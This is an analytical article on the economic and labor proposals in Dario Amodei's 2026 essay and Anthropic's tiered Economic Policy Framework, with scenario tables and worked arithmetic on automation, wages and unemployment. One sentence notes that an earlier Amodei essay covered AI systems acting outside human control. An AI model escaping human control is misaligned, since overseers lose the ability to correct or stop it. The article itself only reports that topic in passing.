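# Economic and Labor Policies in Dario Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential"

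## The essay, the framework published with it, and Amodei's earlier warnings

*Policy on the AI Exponential* is an essay about artificial intelligence and public policy by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He published it on his personal website on 10 June 2026. In the economic part, Amodei warns that AI may soon make the economy grow very fast while leaving many people permanently out of work. He argues that governments should track job losses closely, pay for measures that keep people employed and, if the losses last, fund income support through new taxes. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) released its Economic Policy Framework, a longer document on the same problem with recommendations to the US government for three levels of unemployment.

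Amodei studied neuroscience and worked on AI at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, in 2016. There he developed the idea of scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers add data and computing power. He says in Emily Chang's interview *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) that he left because he no longer trusted the people in charge. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, now its president, and five others. His timetable in the essay depends on the scaling laws. If they hold for another year or two, he writes, the likely result is "powerful AI", his term for systems better than people at most cognitive tasks.

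OpenAI announced its own goals for sharing the gains from AI two days before the essay came out, and on the day of publication President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*.

The essay is Amodei's personal argument, written in the first person, and macroeconomics and tax is the second of its five policy areas. The Framework is an unsigned company proposal that deals only with jobs and cites a lot of economic research. This difference in status is clearest in what each commits to. Amodei writes that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labor, long-term income support for a large part of the labor force will probably be necessary, and he suggests funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Anthropic lists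 similar options but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case, so it has not proposed a universal basic income. The Framework goes further than the essay on job displacement. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support government rules on how fast firms displace workers, which the essay does not mention.

### The essay's three groups of measures

Amodei begins by asking governments to expand their statistics to track job losses from AI. Since early 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has provided data on how people use Claude, but governments hold kinds of data that no company has.

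Amodei next proposes what he calls pro-employment incentives. They include wage insurance (which tops up the income of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs), tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants, and better systems for matching workers with employers. He concedes that such policies cost money and make markets less efficient, but argues that governments should readily accept this, particularly because productivity gains from AI will probably offset it. His argument relies on his growth forecast. If AI displaced office workers without making the economy much more productive, governments would bear the cost with little productivity gain to offset it.

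Long-term macroeconomic support is for the case in which lost jobs do not come back. Amodei names universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not) and universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. He thinks finding meaning and purpose is a more important problem than money, and that policy cannot address it directly. In his view, the best policy can do is slow job loss, provide for those affected and allow more time.

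### The Framework's foundations and tiers

Anthropic begins with three things it thinks the government needs whatever happens. It wants better data, including mandatory reports from AI companies, Anthropic among them, on how customers use their systems and how that use affects workers. It wants a small government unit to interpret the data sector by sector and flag early signs of trouble, modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers, which the US created for the transition after the Second World War. And it wants states to modernize the computer systems behind unemployment insurance (UI), the temporary payments to people who have lost jobs. During the pandemic, many of these systems could not handle the volume of claims, took months to deliver emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

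Anthropic adds three tiers of response to these foundations and separates them by the unemployment rate. That rate is the percentage of the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, who don't have a job. It was 4.3% when the Framework appeared.

| Tier | Trigger | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: baseline economy | About 5% unemployment, with workers changing jobs faster than they can adapt | Capital accounts; wage insurance; tax credits for keeping and redeploying workers; training grants; job matching; easier entry to licensed occupations |
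| Tier 2: recession-level disruption | About 10% unemployment | Longer UI with automatic extensions; help for workers in the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people who have used up UI or cannot find a first job; rules and incentives on the pace of displacement |
| Tier 3: transformative disruption | Unemployment above historical peaks | Lasting income support that converges on a common minimum; public spending on jobs in fields such as teaching and health care; for study, new taxes, basic income, sovereign wealth funds and worker ownership of AI companies |

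Anthropic places capital accounts in Tier 1 even though it admits that they do nothing for someone who loses a job soon. It does so because the accounts compound, so the earlier someone puts money into one, the more it is worth in a crisis.

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because the public understands it and the government measures it regularly. The choice is fair, but the unemployment rate does not count people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic's own description of Tier 3 includes people who stop looking after more than two years, and each of them would lower the rate. The threshold for that tier is also vague, because Anthropic does not say whether it means the US peak of nearly 15% in April 2020 or the one of roughly 25% in 1933. The 20% unemployment that Amodei has warned of would count as Tier 3 by the 2020 figure but as Tier 2 by the 1933 figure.

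The unemployment rate alone is also not enough to tell whether lost jobs will return. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labor market settles, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human labor stays much lower. Both could produce 10% unemployment, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in an enduring restructuring because they tie income more firmly to having a job. It expects to phase out some of the earlier tools if conditions move toward Tier 3.

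For these reasons, Anthropic wants governments to also track how many people are in the labor force, how many work less than they would like, wages, and the labor share. The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, while the rest goes to the owners of capital. Suppose national income doubles from 100 to 200 and the labor share falls from 60% to 25%. Workers' total pay then falls from 60 to 50. If lower wages account for the whole drop, it could happen without anyone losing a job, and the unemployment rate would not rise.

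### The warnings before June 2026

Amodei had made his best-known forecast a year earlier, in May 2025, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The fields at risk included technology, finance, law and consulting. He did not give a probability for the forecast. As a possible remedy, he suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% on the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models.

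The forecast depends on the difference between augmentation and automation. Under augmentation, a person does the job with AI's help. For example, a junior lawyer has Claude summarize a stack of contracts and then writes the advice. Under automation, the AI does the work, and the firm may no longer need the junior lawyer. Anthropic's data in May 2025 showed people using AI mainly for augmentation, but Amodei expected companies to shift toward automation within a couple of years or less. Five months later, Anthropic reported in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) that users were increasingly handing whole tasks to Claude. This is the direction he predicted, but it is weak evidence about employment, since someone who delegates a task may move on to another.

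Taken literally, the forecast's window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. When it opened, unemployment was far below 10%. Amodei has since restated the forecast, and according to the summary that accompanies the transcript of Chang's interview, he still gave one to five years in June 2026, which would move the outer limit to 2031. A forecast is hard to prove wrong if its deadline moves each time it is restated, so Amodei should be held to the May 2025 version.

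The October 2025 article mainly listed nine categories of policy ideas that Anthropic had gathered from economists and policy experts. Anthropic said the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions. It grouped them by how badly AI might hit the labor market, from modest effects to dramatic job losses. The Framework's three tiers clearly build on this grouping, though the article did not use unemployment figures as triggers. Several ideas went into the Framework almost unchanged, including training grants and tax incentives for keeping workers. Taxes on AI use moved from the middle scenario in October to a Tier 3 candidate by June. The Framework left out faster permits for data centers and power lines, which Anthropic had long advocated. Wage insurance, longer UI and basic income, all prominent in June, were not among the nine categories.

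In January 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", which also dealt with biological risks, AI systems that act outside human control, and the use of AI for repression. Labor markets recovered from earlier technologies, but he argued that the pace of AI may overwhelm the mechanisms behind those recoveries. He names two of these mechanisms when he summarizes the argument in a footnote to the June essay. One is the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that producers need more inputs in total, including workers. The other is comparative advantage, the principle that people can still earn a living alongside a competitor who is better at everything, by doing the work in which their disadvantage is smallest.

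### Is the warning marketing?

Critics have long suspected that Amodei's warnings are a sales pitch. Axios noted that he gave the 2025 interview after a day on stage demonstrating how well his company's models could write code, and Amodei acknowledged the contradiction. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and an employer told that AI can do the work of half the junior staff may see a way to save money. By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic had a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

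The most prominent critic is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. Huang called the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). Amodei's forecast was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, a much smaller number. Huang also said that executives who make such claims have a "God complex", confuse jobs with tasks and make it harder for the industry to hire. In July, he again complained that some AI leaders were frightening Americans with predictions of unemployment, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026).

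People often conflate these remarks with harsher ones that Huang made in September. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) reports that he dismissed recent AI fears as a way to generate business for the cybersecurity sector. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that later that month he said those who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although Huang added that he did not know what their motives were. Neither accusation was about jobs. Huang's main point about jobs is that a job is more than the tasks in it, an economic argument that needs an economic answer. Huang is no more disinterested than Amodei, since demand for AI has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company.

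Amodei replies in the essay that he has warned of job losses to give policymakers and companies the best chance to respond, not because he is trying to be a "prophet of doom". He calls enduring displacement undesirable and dangerous, and writes that Anthropic works with customers to find ways of doing more with the staff they have. He gives no figures on how often customers choose that over cutting staff. According to The News International, he said in the interview with Chang that he always discusses remedies as well, but that short clips on social media leave those out and make the warning look like a stunt. He also rejects the advice, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", arguing that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real.

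Amodei's support for taxing his own company counts somewhat in his favor. He told Axios that a token tax was obviously not in his economic interest. But a tax on every AI company would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its competitors, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. Amodei could also have a commercial motive and still be right about AI's effects, since that depends on what happens to employment.

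### The $350 million

Anthropic pledged $350 million alongside the proposals: $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund to test promising policies, and $150 million for a national fellowship program for people early in their careers. The pledge appears in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page that shares the essay's title and introduces the Framework.

On 22 July, the company explained in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) how it would spend the first sum. The fund will support research in five areas: how firms bring AI into the workplace, how workers move to new jobs, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, with none below $1 million. An earlier program had offered researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000, and Anthropic found that it could not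 manage many small awards at once. At the new size, $200 million pays for about seven to forty projects. One unusual project Anthropic suggests is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands selected training programs to see whether they would hold up in a crisis. Anthropic invited proposals in July, but by early December 2026 it had made no widely reported announcement of a grant or of the first pilot it had promised in June. Selection for grants of this size may take longer than that.

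The fellowship has moved faster. Anthropic named it Claude Corps and opened applications the day after the essay appeared. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), 1,000 fellows will learn to use Claude and then spend a year working full-time at nonprofits, with the education nonprofit CodePath as their employer. The NonProfit Times reported in *Anthropic Launches 'Claude Corps' With $150M Pledge* that fellows will earn $85,000 a year and that the program will begin with 100 of them. Gamboa (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* that at least 400 host organizations will each receive $10,000 and free use of Claude, and that Anthropic will review the program after its first year.

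The first group was due to start in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*. It is unclear whether it did. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that on 26 October a food bank in Texas was still looking forward to two fellows arriving "soon". Anthropic announced that day that it would add consultants for shorter projects. CodePath's *Claude Corps* page invites applications for a third group, to start in August 2027. Even at full size, the program would give 1,000 people a year's work. It is a trial of one way to spread AI skills, and is far too small to cushion job losses on the scale that Amodei describes.

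Anthropic has suggested that the June pledge may fall short. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, it cited the $200 million research commitment and wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed". It also announced a separate plan to commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations or pay money directly to particular groups of people. At the June valuation, that stake would be worth about $48 billion, more than 100 times the $350 million. The plan still needed shareholder approval, in a vote due after the company's stock market listing. Critics quoted by the Associated Press see such giving by AI companies as a bid for public goodwill.

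## The warning of very fast growth with high inequality

Governments usually treat economic growth as fragile. Higher taxes can pay for public services and reduce inequality, but they may also slow the economy, so politicians weigh these benefits against growth. Amodei thinks this approach has generally been right, but he suspects powerful AI will change the situation, because growth would become easy and the main difficulty would be sharing the proceeds.

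Amodei argues that if powerful AI did most cognitive tasks far better than people, it would speed up science, technology and the running of businesses. It could also help build better AI, which would speed them up further. But it could replace human thinking in general, whereas earlier machines replaced particular skills, and it would change the economy faster than they did. He concludes that job losses could be larger than in the past and could last, and that the economy could get stuck in a state of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality".

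The June essay gives no figure for hypergrowth. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated Amodei's earlier suggestion that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, could grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period. The US economy normally grows by about 2% a year and so doubles in 35 years. At 10% it would double in about seven years, and at 20% in about four.

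Amodei also explained in January why such a setting might be hard to change. He argued that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing ordinary people's work. If the economy stops needing it, people lose their leverage, and a small, very rich group could control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age, and Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion in January, was already a larger share. Amodei could imagine AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. Musk's fortune predates most of AI's economic effects, as Amodei acknowledges, so it shows that wealth can become this concentrated without mass job loss.

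### Why employment may not recover this time

Technology has displaced most of a workforce before. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Now only a few percent do, and the people who left farming found work in factories and later in offices. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course.

One reason is the speed of AI progress. Amodei wrote in January that in two years AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. People cannot retrain that fast. He concedes that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not stop employment from eventually recovering.

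His argument about AI's breadth is more relevant to whether the job losses last. Farm workers could move to factories because threshing machines could not do factory work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar abilities, so someone who loses one would normally try another, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at the new jobs that would normally appear as old ones disappear. If so, the economy could create plenty of new work but little of it for people.

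Amodei also worries about who will lose their jobs. Anthropic's models progressed from mediocre to strong to very strong coders, and he sees the same progression beginning in office work generally. Displacement would then move up the range of human ability, hitting less able people first, and ability is harder to change than a profession. He fears that these people could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". There is less evidence for this order of displacement than for the breadth of AI's effects, because what machines find hard often differs from what people find hard. For example, walking over uneven ground takes little intelligence for a person but a great deal of computation for a robot. Displacement may follow this order within office work, but a cleaner could well keep a job longer than a consultant.

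Amodei's last reason is that AI companies quickly find and fix what their models do badly. People have stayed employed alongside earlier machines by doing the tasks the machines didn't do, but AI may soon do those tasks too.

He also responds to several objections. Many companies will adopt AI slowly, but he thinks this only delays the problem, and that start-ups with few staff may replace the slow companies. People could move into physical work, but AI could speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, though he doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

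### What comparative advantage would pay

Economists usually answer fears of this kind with the principle of comparative advantage. Because AI capacity is limited, some work would still be worth leaving to people. The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine how much that work would pay.

Suppose an hour of AI time costs $200, and in that hour the AI can review 1,000 contracts or draft 100 wills. A person can review two contracts or draft one will in an hour. The AI is 500 times faster at contracts but only 100 times faster at wills, so the person should draft wills. But the AI can draft a will for $2, so a client may still hire the person, but for no more than about $2. Comparative advantage therefore raises the person's pay from 40 cents an hour for reviewing contracts to only about $2 an hour for drafting wills.

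Small costs could remove even those earnings. If hiring a person and checking their work costs 50 cents more per will than using the AI, the most they can earn is $1.50. If it costs $2 more, nobody will hire them. Amodei makes the same point without numbers, saying that when AI is thousands of times more productive, tiny transaction costs may make it pointless to trade with people. A minimum wage would also rule out the job, leaving the person unemployed instead of badly paid.

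The weak point in the example is the $200. If compute were scarce and had many valuable uses, an hour of it might cost $5,000. A will written by the AI would then cost $50, and the person could charge up to $50 for one. People's pay would therefore depend on compute staying expensive. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that compute may earn very high returns at first, possibly for a long time, but that it earns no more than other capital once companies have built enough of it.

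A low wage would also buy more if AI made most things cheap. But AI cannot make more land, and Korinek and Suh find that resources in fixed supply worsen the outlook for wages.

### When wages would collapse

Korinek and Suh mainly study how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task that humans can. They break all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computation.

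Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also pushes displaced workers into that shrinking set of tasks, where they compete with one another. Investment helps workers because adding machines to do the automated tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

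Workers can lose this race in two ways. The first happens if there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, because machines will then eventually do all of them. However much people save and invest, the wage then falls to what an equivalent machine earns, which is the $2 cap applied to the whole economy.

If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With the paper's illustrative figures, the capital stock grows by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that still need people shrinks faster than that, wages collapse and then stagnate. If it shrinks more slowly, wages keep rising, and they rise fastest when the share shrinks by 9% a year. In the paper's business-as-usual case, which roughly matches the past century's growth in advanced countries, the share shrinks by 1% a year. Automation would have to be about 18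 times faster than that for wages to collapse in this way.

Wages can collapse well before machines do everything. Labor stops being scarce once the ratio of automated to human tasks exceeds the ratio of capital to labor. In the paper's starting economy, machines do 61% of tasks, and the ratio of capital to labor is 4.6. If automation jumped to 82% with no new investment, people would still do 18% of tasks, but the formulas give 31% more output and a 64% lower wage. This is a small-scale example of hypergrowth with hyper-inequality.

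Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages change over time. If machines take over all tasks within five years, wages collapse after about three years. If AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages also collapse, but they start rising again around the ninth year, when investment catches up. The second case is the temporary shock that Anthropic describes in its Framework, and the first is the enduring restructuring. A government looking only at wages in the early years might not be able to tell which one it faces.

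The paper partly strengthens Amodei's case. He treats speed as a short-term problem, but Korinek and Suh show that automation can be fast enough to hold wages down permanently, even when there is still work for people. They describe the conditions under which this would happen but do not predict that it will. They also assume that wages adjust until everyone has a job, so their model cannot show how much unemployment automation would cause.

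### How much growth to expect

Other economists have expected far less from AI. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize that year, estimated that AI would raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this estimate with the 18% annual growth in Korinek's scenarios.

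Despite the gap between these numbers, the two sides use similar methods and disagree mostly about how much work AI will do and how much it will raise productivity on that work. Acemoglu adds up the cost savings from AI across the economy's tasks, weighting each task by its share of spending. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a technical report Anthropic published in September, builds on the same calculation and sets out three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. As a first approximation, it multiplies the labor share (0.6) by the share of work done with AI and by the productivity gain on that work (as a natural logarithm). The modest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.7%, which is almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, though reached by 2030. The extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14%.

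Acemoglu's estimate is starting to look low on those questions. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could be used for 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it about 10% of the time on those tasks. Combined with their starting assumptions about gains, these figures imply that AI has already raised productivity by 0.25% to 0.4%, a third to a half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. This is a rough check, because the 10% is their own judgment from business surveys.

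Acemoglu was among the economists who commented on a draft of the technical report. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse its conclusions, and it does not say who made which criticisms. Economists outside the company also now take large effects seriously. In July, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) wrote in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that AI will probably bring major changes to the US economy, though they consider the size and timing highly uncertain. They study different combinations of faster growth, inequality, job loss and a higher share of income for capital, and do not assume that all of these will occur together.

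### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, and his colleagues divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, meaning those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62% of employment, and AI directly affects only their tasks. Everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers, feels the effects indirectly. When AI takes over knowledge work, some knowledge workers must look for jobs in the other group and are unemployed while they search.

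The main inputs are how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity, how much of the work it does alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Two other inputs determine how quickly displaced workers find jobs. In the extreme scenario, a knowledge worker's search for a job outside knowledge work is 4% as effective as the search of someone already working there, compared with 17% in normal times.

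| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
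| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario is closest to the essay. Its growth rate is in the middle of Amodei's 10–20% range, and its unemployment rate is near the bottom of the 10–20% he warned of in 2025. This does not confirm his forecast, because Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs to illustrate a range of views and attach no probabilities to the results. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, one of the report's authors, as saying the scenarios "are not predetermined".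 In July, McCrory had written that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far, as Fortune (2026) reported. His observation is compatible with all three scenarios, which barely diverge before 2028.

Inequality in the extreme scenario differs from the kind Amodei fears. Total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners. Among workers, professionals and office staff lose out, with 17.9% of them unemployed. Manual workers gain because a more productive economy needs more of what they do. For example, if AI speeds up building designs and permits, construction companies need more builders. Professionals earn more than manual workers on average today, so some pay gaps could narrow even as the gap between owners and everyone else widens. This depends on Korinek and colleagues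 leaving out advances in robotics, which Amodei expects AI to speed up.

The sources of growth also differ from those in the essay. Amodei puts faster science first, but in the extreme scenario AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Nearly all the growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply and from the investment that follows. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the effect on innovation a likely lower bound because it omits some ways better research could lead to more automation. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive web page accompanying the report, more than one reviewer also thought the report might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

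In the paper's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would bring knowledge workers' income back to its no-AI level. This would use up a little over a third of the economy's gain from AI. In a variant where AI replaces workers just as aggressively but raises productivity only moderately, and where capital is slow to expand, GDP is just 7.2% higher. Compensating knowledge workers would then take 84% of the gain. AI could therefore bring much of the inequality with little of the very fast growth that Amodei counts on to pay for his remedies.

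Whether the average worker gains also depends on how quickly investors can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% above the no-AI path. It would be 9.2% below that path if capital responded much less to higher returns, and 30% above it if investors could add any amount of capital without changing the return.

Korinek and colleagues leave out several things that could make the outcome worse. Their model has no recessions or financial crises, and no further job losses caused by laid-off workers spending less. Displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the going wage there, although in reality they often take a large pay cut. The model also leaves out government policy, which could make the outcome better. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

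### What Americans expect

Anthropic had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to see which scenario the public finds plausible. The survey asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues then entered the answers into their model.

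The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6% in 2030. About one respondent in ten gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. But answers varied widely, with 39% expecting AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030 and 40% saying that it never would.

The 4.6% unemployment figure comes from running respondents' beliefs about AI through the model, not from any respondent's own prediction of unemployment. The model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey did not cover. The results come only from the 3,259 respondents, about 30%, who answered all five questions. People willing to guess at every question may have firmer views about AI than those who are not.

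### Where the extreme scenario falls in the Framework

Unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9%, slightly above the 10% of Tier 2. That is well below Tier 3 if the historical peak is that of 2020 or 1933. Gizmodo's headline about the Framework used 25%. Korinek and colleagues instead compare their result with annual averages, which peaked at just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. By that measure, the extreme scenario would be in Tier 3.

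The difference matters because Anthropic leaves new taxes and lasting income support to Tier 3. In the extreme scenario, the economy doubles about every five years and 15% of GDP moves from workers to owners. If Tier 3 begins at 15% or 25% unemployment, the main response in that scenario would still be longer unemployment benefits and other temporary help.

How quickly wages fall affects the tier even more. In the main version of the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay moves halfway each year toward the level at which employers would hire all of them. If pay hardly adjusts, unemployment reaches 15.2%, above the 2020 peak. If it adjusts immediately, knowledge workers' wages end up 42% below the no-AI path, and unemployment is only 3.1%. That rate is lower than when Anthropic published the Framework, and too low to trigger even Tier 1.

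## Why automating 90% of a job differs from automating all of it

Amodei accepts that AI is making people more productive today, but he expects that phase to end once AI can do whole jobs. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the longer version of his Bloomberg interview with Chang, he says that when machines automate 90% of a job, people become ten times as productive in the other 10%, "but eventually it gets close to 100%". People then need something else to do, and he is "truly uncertain" how that will turn out in the long run.

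Amodei's example is Anthropic's software engineers. AI writes all or almost all of their code, which still makes them more productive. But he was beginning to see signs that some people gain nothing from working with the AI, and that letting the AI work alone would be better. Anthropic also needs more "forward deployed engineers", who combine technical work with talking to customers, but he admits that not every software engineer would fit that role.

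### Did Amodei change his mind?

Amodei gave only the first half of the argument on 5 May, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services where he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Recalling recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". He also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a big disruption.

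Fortune treated this as a change of position. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or gloomy forecasts had become too politically damaging for Anthropic. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why...* that Amodei had moderated his view in May and "reescalated" in June.

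The order of events was probably different. The photo above the July article shows Amodei during the Bloomberg interview, and its caption gives the date as 30 April. Egypt Independent printed the same date, but under a picture by the same photographer, so it doesn't independently confirm it. In the transcript, Amodei talks about the first quarter of 2026 as already over, which fits that date. Bloomberg also filmed in other places and may have recorded on more than one day, so it is likely but not certain that the passage about jobs was recorded on 30 April.

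If the date is right, Amodei described the step to 100% in the interview five days before he left it out when appearing with Dimon. The interview is therefore not evidence that he became more alarmed after May. Lichtenberg's evidence for June is the essay, which came later. In it, Amodei writes that enduring job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

But Amodei had held this view for a long time. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that the remaining 10% would expand to employ almost everyone, but that in the long run AI would become so effective and cheap that "this will no longer apply". In January 2026, he made the same argument about farming. Threshing machines and seed drills took over parts of the work and made farmers more productive. Combine harvesters and tractors then did nearly all of it, and farm employment collapsed. So in his May remark,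 at an event for the financial industry, he was more likely stressing the reassuring half of an old argument than responding to new evidence.

### How many workers the last 10% needs

Amodei gives no formula, but simple supply-and-demand arithmetic shows what his argument depends on. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours, and AI takes over nine of them at no cost. The lawyer can then finish ten contracts in the time one used to take. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the work, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is 10 when *a* is 90% and 100 when *a* is 99%.

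Whether lawyers keep their jobs depends on how many more contracts clients buy. Suppose competition makes the price fall in step with the work, to 1 − *a* of its old level. How buyers respond depends on the demand elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If *e* stays the same at every price, purchases grow by a factor of (1 − *a*)^(−*e*). Each contract needs only 1 − *a* as much work as before, so employment changes by this factor:

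(1 − *a*)^(−*e*) × (1 − *a*) = (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*)

If AI automates 90% of the work and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, clients buy about 32 times as many contracts, and the number of lawyers rises to 3.2 times its old level. With an elasticity of 1, clients buy ten times as many contracts, and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 3.2 times as many, and about two thirds of the lawyers lose their jobs. If AI does all the work, clients don't need lawyers for contracts, however many they buy.

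The table gives employment as a multiple of its starting level. In the last column, the elasticity is 1.5 at the original price, but demand follows a straight line, so clients gradually run out of uses for contracts. Even if contracts were free, clients would want only 2.5 times as many as at the start.

| Share of work automated | Output per worker | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 | *e* starts at 1.5, then falls |
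|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 10× | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 100× | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 100% | no labor needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a constant elasticity of 1.5, employment keeps rising until AI takes over the last task, and then it drops to zero. This is unrealistic, because clients would have to buy 1,000 times as many contracts once AI does 99% of the work. In the last column, employment peaks at only 4% above its starting level, when AI does about a sixth of the work, and then declines. Economists who measured the elasticity at today's price would get 1.5 in both cases, so they could not tell from it whether a tenfold fall in price would triple the number of lawyers or eliminate three quarters of them.

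The formula also assumes AI is free. If AI's share of each contract costs as much as the remaining human work, the price falls only to 20% of its old level. With an elasticity of 1, clients spend the same amount as before, but half of it now pays for AI, so employment halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment grows by 12% instead of tripling.

Prices may also fall less than the amount of human work does. If lawyers' time made up half the original price, and offices and insurance the rest, automating 90% of the lawyers' work would cut the price by just 45%. Employment would then fall to about a quarter of its old level, even with an elasticity of 1.5. If a firm has so little competition that it does not cut its price, clients have no reason to buy more, and the firm needs only a tenth of its lawyers.

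These corrections all reduce employment, so the 90% stage is less safe for workers than Amodei's remark suggests. They leave out the two main effects that could raise employment. Growth elsewhere in the economy could give clients more to spend, and lawyers could use the time they save to provide a better service.

### Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law

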